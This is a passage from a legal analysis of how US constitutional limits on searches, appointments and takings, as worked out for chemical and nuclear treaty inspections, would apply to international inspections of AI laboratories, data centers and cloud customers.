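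A country that gives less than full access under the clause must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way, and it may not use the clause to hide a violation. Ronald Rotunda, then a law professor at the University of Illinois, objected in *The Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors could not tell whether a country was hiding something unless they were allowed to inspect. He also noted that only the government could invoke the clause, not the company whose premises would be inspected.

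Every other member can also use the clause. Hersey and Ventura asked how the United States would react if Iran kept inspectors out of a factory to protect the owner's rights. American officials would assume a cover-up, and other governments could fairly assume the same about the United States. It is normal for a country to have its own search rules. Australia's chemical weapons law, for example, has separate warrants for compliance and challenge inspections (Australian Government, 2014). The problem is governments that control their judges, because they could produce a constitutional objection whenever they needed one.

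Leaving the clause out would not have removed that weakness, because a government determined to hide a weapons plant can refuse inspectors with or without a legal excuse. The United States would also have risked breaking the treaty each time a judge applied the Fourth Amendment.

Rotunda also noticed that paragraph 41 applies only to challenge inspections. The Senate had attached a statement that the convention requires nothing the Constitution prohibits, but the convention forbids reservations to its articles, and other countries might not accept the Senate's reading. The United States would therefore have a weaker excuse if a judge refused a warrant for a routine inspection, which is one reason the standard for routine warrants needed to be easy to meet.

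### Which Fourth Amendment objections Congress answered

Most of the constitutional attacks came before Congress passed the Act and were aimed at proposals that gave owners less protection than the Act does. *Harmonizing the Chemical Weapons Convention with the United States Constitution* (Stockton, with Edward Tanzman and Barry Kellman, 1992), a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, recommended routine inspections without warrants at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 plants. It also proposed barring courts from stopping an inspection with an injunction. Under its proposal, an owner whose rights had been violated could sue for money afterward.

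Rotunda replied that money can compensate for property the government takes but not for an unconstitutional search, just as it cannot compensate for censorship. Pilon, of the Cato Institute, made the same comparison in Senate testimony. Hersey and Ventura argued that a ban on injunctions would itself be unconstitutional. These critics largely won, as the inspection rules Congress enacted require consent or a warrant and do not ban injunctions.

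Stockton had also suggested that federal contractors should waive their Fourth Amendment rights as a condition of their contracts. Rotunda objected to this too, and the 1998 Act forbids such a condition for these inspections. Congress also added a procedure for claims over lost trade secrets, as Rotunda had demanded.

Rotunda's argument from *Barlow's* became much weaker once the Act required warrants. Rotunda reasoned that if OSHA could not enter a workplace without a warrant, international inspectors with broader powers certainly could not. But *Barlow's* also allowed warrants based on neutral standards, and the Act provides for such warrants.

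Another of Rotunda's arguments is still partly valid. In *Chandler v. Miller* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down Georgia's drug tests for political candidates, partly because a drug user could pass by abstaining before the test. Rotunda thought the CWC had the same defect, because inspectors could search trucks leaving a plant but not the trunks of employees' cars. Congress left that gap in place by generally excluding personal cars from inspection to protect privacy. But *Chandler* concerned searches without a warrant, and a judge's approval would make a chemical inspection much easier to defend.

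Hersey and Ventura gave four reasons why an administrative warrant was wrong for a challenge inspection: the target might be a home or an unrelated business, the search was unlikely to find anything, its scope was very broad, and it singled out one site instead of following a general plan. The last reason is the most persuasive, since a general plan justified the relaxed standard in *Camara*. Congress reached the same result by requiring a criminal warrant.

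Pilon argued that making the convention constitutional would defeat its purpose, because inspectors would no longer have guaranteed access. This was too pessimistic about routine visits, since a judge must issue the warrant if the paperwork is in order. But Pilon had a point about challenge inspections. The Act protects a suspected site from entry until someone can produce evidence, and the lack of evidence may be the reason for wanting to inspect.

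### Whether the inspectors need a federal appointment

In testimony published as the Federalist Society's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty is Unconstitutional* (1997), John Yoo, a law professor at Berkeley, treated the Appointments Clause as a more serious problem than the Fourth Amendment. Under that clause, the president appoints the most senior federal officers with the Senate's consent, and Congress may let the president alone, the courts or department heads appoint the rest. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law is an officer.

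Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors were officers of the United States. He reasoned that if no federal statute gave them access, a plant owner could keep them out, so their right to enter must come from federal power. They would use that power to choose and search American sites. Courts and attorneys general had treated tax inspectors and even army chaplains as officers. Yet no American official had appointed the OPCW's staff, and voters could hold no one responsible for what they did. Pilon agreed, and added that the people had never given Congress a power to search Americans that it could hand to foreign officials.

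Yoo offered several remedies. American officials could carry out the search while the international team watched and advised. The president or the commerce secretary could appoint the inspectors as officers, since the Constitution does not require officers to be citizens, though anyone who also worked for a foreign government would need Congress's permission. A federal judge could review each request to inspect a site, provided that the judge could refuse it.

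Congress adopted the last remedy for owners who refuse consent but did not fully adopt the others. Federal officials lead and escort the visit, but the international team does the inspecting. Yoo might also see the instruction to issue routine warrants "promptly" as close to a rubber stamp, although the judge must first check that the affidavit covers every point.

Later case law has weakened the objection. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court said that an officer must hold a continuing position established by law and exercise significant authority. An OPCW inspector who spends a few days at a Texas plant works for an international organization and holds no continuing federal position. An inspector stationed at one American site for years under a federal statute would be a closer case.

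The Supreme Court's main decision on the Act, *Bond v. United States* (2014), left these questions open because it concerned the Act's criminal ban, not inspections. Federal prosecutors had charged Carol Anne Bond with using a chemical weapon after she spread irritating chemicals on a romantic rival's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The Court held that the ban did not reach such a local crime. Warrants for inspections were always meant to be unusual because the Justice Department expected most owners to consent, partly since the chemical industry supported the convention.

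### The nuclear version

The IAEA calls its visits under the Additional Protocol "complementary access". The 2006 statute that allows them copies much of the chemical law, including the right to refuse "for any reason or no reason" and the qualified protection for research data. The two laws differ most in how they treat suspicion and short notice.

| | CWC routine inspection | CWC challenge inspection | Additional Protocol visit |
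|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant if the owner refuses | Administrative | Criminal | Administrative |
| What justifies choosing the site | Selection under the convention's procedures | Probable cause to believe there is a violation | A neutral plan, or probable cause to believe a required report is wrong or incomplete |
| Entry with neither consent nor a warrant | Not provided for | Not provided for | Possible at two hours' notice or less |

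Under the U.S. Code, the government can use an administrative warrant to inspect a nuclear-related site on suspicion, but it needs specific evidence that a report is wrong and that the site holds proof of the error. The practical difference from a criminal warrant may therefore be small. An owner who refuses an authorized visit faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 a day.

The short-notice exception applies only when IAEA inspectors already visiting a nuclear site ask to see another building there within two hours, before anyone could remove evidence. Because that leaves little time to get a warrant, the government may enter without one and without consent, but only "to the extent such access is consistent with the Fourth Amendment".

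Congress did not say which entries would pass that test. The government's best argument would be that a licensed nuclear plant belongs to a closely regulated industry. That argument is much weaker for a university laboratory or a factory that makes parts for nuclear equipment, though the Additional Protocol can also give inspectors access to them. The IAEA normally has to give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting such places, which leaves time to ask for a warrant.

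## Applying the entry rules to AI laboratories and data centers

An AI inspection law modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 would use administrative warrants for routine inspections and criminal search warrants for challenge inspections. That system would work well for counting chips, but it has no provision for inspectors who stay for years.

Recent legal work on AI helps only indirectly, because it tends to concern domestic regulation. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025), a student note in a Harvard law journal, examines what the government may learn about cloud companies' customers. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser 2026) considers laws that make developers publish trade secrets. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025) discusses government approval of AI models and secrecy for AI research, but has no chapter on searches. The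 closest legal debate about foreign inspectors concerned chemical plants in the 1990s, so a court would have to reason from that debate and from rulings about hotels, kennels and lobster boats.

### Counting chips at a registered data center

Suppose inspectors pick a registered data center in Virginia at random and the owner refuses to let them in. Federal lawyers would give a judge the same kind of affidavit they would use for a chemical plant, but based on the chip register instead of the plant's declaration. Under *Camara* and *Barlow's*, that should be enough for an administrative warrant, even without evidence of cheating. The warrant could limit inspectors to reading the serial numbers on a sample of chips, which is less intrusive than going through a chemical plant's production records.

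Congress would have to change some details. Data centers often have tenants, and a landlord generally cannot consent to a search of a tenant's locked room, so the government would need consent from, or a warrant for, each firm whose chips the inspectors want to see. The chemical law also limits many plants to two routine visits a year, which is too few for a register that changes every 90 days. Congress could allow more visits, as long as a fixed schedule or a random draw still determined which sites were visited.

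Permanent cameras are a harder problem because they would record all year, while a warrant for a chemical inspection states the latest time the inspection may end.

### Searching for a hidden cluster

Suppose China suspects that a warehouse in Ohio holds an unregistered cluster, and the US government agrees to an inspection. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant, so Congress would have to make it a crime to run an unregistered cluster above the agreed size.

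Evidence might be easier to find than in a chemical weapons case, where the accusing country may have only a spy's report. A large cluster uses a lot of electricity, gives off heat, and contains chips that leave a sales record. American officials could collect the utility and sales records themselves. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court treated thermal imaging of a home as a search, but Lu notes that the ruling rested mainly on the special protection of homes. A thermal image of a warehouse would be easier to defend.

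High power use alone would not be enough, since cryptocurrency miners and ordinary cloud companies also use a lot of power. The smallest clusters that MIRI's draft covers have three eight-chip servers and draw only about 30 kilowatts, which would hardly stand out on an industrial electricity bill. If a software alert prompted the request, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest, the judge would want to know how often the software is wrong.

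The 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft is short but possible to meet, because a judge can issue a warrant within minutes once the evidence is ready. If the judge refused, the United States would break the agreement unless it contained a constitutional clause like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The draft would allow searches of every employee who leaves the site during those 24 hours, but these would be very hard to justify before a judge has found probable cause. Guarding the servers would be easier to justify. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court suggested that police could guard a hotel's guest register while a judge considered the owner's objections.

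### Inspectors with permanent access

The government could not get either kind of warrant for whole-lab inspection. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant to describe "particularly" the place to search and the things to seize, but a warrant for whole-lab inspection would have to cover nearly every room, message and file in the company, with no end date. The government could not use criminal warrants either, because it would lack probable cause to believe that every frontier developer was breaking the law.

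*Camara* would give the government little support here, because reading researchers' messages is far more personal than inspecting housing, and the inspectors' findings could lead to punishment. The chemical law's qualified protection for research data would not help a company much, since the purpose of whole-lab inspection is to gain access to research.

A warrant does not require anyone to answer questions. To make employees talk, Congress would have to give someone the power to summon them, and they could still refuse to give incriminating answers. Posting inspectors for long periods would also revive John Yoo's objection that such inspectors need a federal appointment.

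Congress could authorize renewable inspection warrants. Judges already authorize wiretaps for up to 30 days at a time, and police must limit their listening to relevant calls. But a wiretap requires probable cause, so a renewable warrant that required no suspicion would go considerably beyond existing practice. It would have the best chance of being upheld if it covered only the logs of the largest computing jobs and excluded staff messages.

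### Whether AI is a closely regulated industry

The government would not need a warrant if AI were a closely regulated industry and the inspections were reasonable. The Supreme Court has put only four industries in this category: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles, and the Court upheld the search. In *Patel*, it refused to add hotels, which Los Angeles had required to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court thought that treating hotels as closely regulated would turn a narrow exception into the general rule.

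The Tenth Circuit's *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), a case about dog kennels, draws four factors from these rulings:

- the history of warrantless inspections in the industry;
- how extensive and intrusive its regulation is;
- whether other jurisdictions regulate it in a similar way;
- whether it would threaten public welfare if left unregulated.

AI fits the first three factors poorly. AI developers have no history of warrantless inspections, and the federal rules that apply to them are mostly general business rules, which the Supreme Court did not count in *Patel*. When the Court decided *Burger*, 38 states had laws like New York's. California's AI laws, as Musser describes them, require disclosure but do not provide for inspections of laboratories.

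The government's best argument is that AI is dangerous, and its lawyers could quote AI developers' own warnings about their models. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Supreme Court reasoned that a test based only on an industry's history of regulation would be absurd, because a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never qualify for warrantless inspection. The Tenth Circuit accepts that a substantial new threat can make up for a lack of history. But nuclear power is also subject to detailed licensing and safety rules, and AI so far has few comparable rules.

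The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). That provision alone could not make AI a closely regulated industry. As the Tenth Circuit reads *Patel*, a court deciding whether an industry is closely regulated must set aside the inspection rule under challenge, because otherwise the existence of any inspection rule would be enough to justify it. Licensing, compulsory tests, security standards and required records would count toward closely regulated status. If Congress imposed these and enforced them for some years, developers would have every reason to expect federal inspectors, but they might still not expect Chinese inspectors to read their messages.

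Congress would also have to define the industry narrowly. In 2023, the Fifth Circuit refused to treat charter fishing boats as part of the closely regulated commercial fishing industry because the two businesses differed too much. A hospital with 24 AI chips could argue that it has even less in common with a frontier laboratory than charter boats have with commercial fishing.

Even in a closely regulated industry, a warrantless inspection must pass the three-part test from *Burger*. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary, and the statute must limit inspectors enough to substitute for a warrant. Preventing an AI catastrophe would satisfy the first requirement.

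Necessity would be harder to prove. A company can stop a computing job or delete a log within minutes, which is a reason to allow surprise inspections. But the government can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the company, and the Tenth Circuit wants evidence from practice that such warrants do not work. Surprise would be even less necessary if companies had to keep logs that nobody could alter.

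Whole-lab inspection would probably fail the third requirement because inspectors would decide for themselves which conversations to read. New York's law let officers visit junkyards only during business hours and examine only vehicles, parts and certain records.

A recent case about lobster boats suggests that continuous monitoring of machines has a better chance of being upheld. Maine requires federally permitted lobster boats to carry trackers that report their location whenever they are in the water. The First Circuit upheld the rule in November 2025 as a reasonable inspection of a closely regulated industry (Environmental Law Reporter, *Thompson v. Wilson*, 2025). The court called the tracking "minimally intrusive" and uniform across the industry (Noyes, *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats*, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case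 on October 5, 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it (ABC News, *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman*, 2026).

Chips that reported their own location, or meters that reported a data center's power use, would resemble the boat trackers. But Maine's lawyers, Frey, Wright and Dafoe (2026), write in *Brief in Opposition* that the lobstermen had conceded that their industry was closely regulated. AI companies would first dispute that their own industry is closely regulated.

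### Consent as a condition of a license

Congress might instead require frontier developers to hold a license and treat accepting one as consent to inspection. Kansas law similarly treated a kennel license as consent to unannounced inspections. Scott Johnson, who trained bird dogs on his homestead under such a license, challenged this arrangement with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. A district court dismissed their challenge, but the Tenth Circuit revived it in 2024.

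After a trial, the district court ruled for the couple in June 2025, according to the Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). The court found that boarding and training kennels were not closely regulated and that routine warrantless inspections were unconstitutional. Kansas therefore could not require owners to accept those inspections to renew their licenses.

Kansas had a weak case. It conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous, and only nine states had similar inspections. It had also never sought an administrative warrant for a routine visit, although getting a search warrant in Kansas can take 15 minutes or less. The government could make a much stronger case about frontier AI, but it would still have to show that the inspections themselves were reasonable, because the Kansas license condition failed once the searches were found unreasonable. *Petitioner's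 Reply Brief*, by the lobsterman's lawyers, Garrison, Gilliam and colleagues (2026), says that Maine also made its boat trackers a condition of the fishing license. That condition survived because the First Circuit found the tracking reasonable.

Licensing could still support narrower inspections. The Kansas couple did not challenge the inspection before an owner first receives a license, and the court left it in place, along with inspections after a complaint. Congress could likewise require an inspection before a new data center opens. That would be easier to defend than permanent access to a laboratory, but the Kansas court did not decide whether such inspections are constitutional.

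### The Hercules plant and consent by contract

A company can also agree to inspections by contract, and voluntary consent removes the need for a warrant. The Soviet inspections at the Hercules plant in Utah are a precedent. The 1987 missile treaty gave the Soviet Union rights against the United States, not against Hercules. The company most likely consented, since it had good commercial reasons to accommodate the Pentagon, an important customer for its missile motors.

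Frontier AI developers depend less on the Pentagon than the contractors that hosted Soviet monitors did, and whole-lab inspectors would ask for far more access than those monitors sought. Some developers might agree anyway if their competitors in both countries had to accept the same inspections. But a company could later change its mind, and a contract that made it pay damages for shutting inspectors out would not restore their access.

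The government could offer contracts or cheap land for data centers to companies that agreed to inspections. Congress would have to leave the 1998 Act's ban on such conditions for contractors out of the new law. A company could then argue, as the kennel owners did, that the government was using benefits to obtain a right it could not take outright. A waiver limited to counting chips would be easier to defend than one covering everything in the company.

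A company's consent would not settle other people's claims either. It would generally cover offices and work accounts, but not employees' own phones.

### Cloud customers and their data

Many companies train AI models on chips they rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Lu concludes that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of how much computing power a customer bought or used. Such records resemble the dialed phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), which the Supreme Court left unprotected because the phone company kept them for its own business. The customer's encrypted files are probably protected. Law professor Orin Kerr has argued against this view, saying that encryption is like writing in code or a foreign language, which never created a right to privacy.

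In Lu's view, a chip count raises little difficulty for customers, because inspectors would see the hardware but not the files. Scher and Thiergart's proposal to re-run part of the computing work would expose a customer's code and data, so inspectors would need the customer's consent or a suitable warrant.

Lu argues that a cloud company forced to search customers' files may become an agent of the government, so that the Fourth Amendment applies to its searches too. Requiring the company to report only what it already knows would be legally safer. Many customers hold their own encryption keys, and Lu contends that forcing a cloud company to write a decryption tool would violate the company's freedom of speech.

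It is also unclear whether customers consent by accepting a cloud company's terms of service. A federal court in California held in 2020 that a customer had agreed to let Microsoft scan files on its OneDrive service. But the Sixth Circuit had earlier held that an internet provider's right to read customers' email did not end the customers' privacy in it.

In June 2026, *Chatrie v. United States* strengthened the customers' position. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had used a warrant to obtain phone location records from Google. The Supreme Court held that obtaining the records was a search and sent the case back for a ruling on whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). Justice Kagan wrote for a 6–3 majority that people keep their privacy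 even if they opt into Google's location history (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

*Chatrie*, which was decided after Lu's note came out, supports the note's argument that data can stay private when another company holds it. But the ruling concerned a person's movements, and a court might give a company's training data less protection.

*Chatrie* may matter more for whole-lab inspection. An AI developer's logs can include users' conversations, which are often more revealing than a location record, and the developer's consent might not be enough to let inspectors read them. Removing the conversations before inspectors see the logs would avoid much of this problem.

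### Trade secrets and compensation

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Takings Clause. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confidential pesticide data while the law promised secrecy. The Court held that the EPA could not use that data to approve competitors' products without compensating Monsanto.

AI developers depend heavily on trade secrets. Musser explains that copyright doesn't cover a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because they have no human author, and that patents seldom fit improvements in data and technique. That leaves trade secret law, which stops protecting a secret once it becomes public.

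In December 2025, xAI challenged AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish general information about their training data, as an unconstitutional taking of its property. A federal court refused to block the law in March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it threatened any actual secrets. The company's appeal was pending in June 2026. Inspectors reading code and research notes would see much more than AB 2013 requires developers to publish, so a company challenging an inspection would not have xAI's difficulty in showing a threat to actual secrets.

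A company would still have to show that letting inspectors see a trade secret amounts to taking it. The secret would keep most of its value if the inspectors told nobody, but a leak to a competitor could destroy that value. MIRI's draft would send inspection results to both the American and Chinese governments. Courts have little precedent on this question. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, the First Circuit struck down a Massachusetts law that would have revealed tobacco formulas, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons.

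The Massachusetts law also had no procedure for compensation, and Musser gives this as a reason it failed. In *Monsanto*, by contrast, the Court approved a system that sent companies to arbitration first. An AI inspection law should therefore include a way to claim compensation.

The chemical weapons law, in section 6713 of Title 22, lets a company sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims over property that international inspectors take. Once the company makes an initial case that an inspector took or revealed its confidential information, the government must disprove it. That could be very difficult with AI, because foreign hackers also try to steal developers' secrets, and the government might be unable to show who was responsible for a leak. If the secret was how to train a leading model, the claim could run into billions of dollars.
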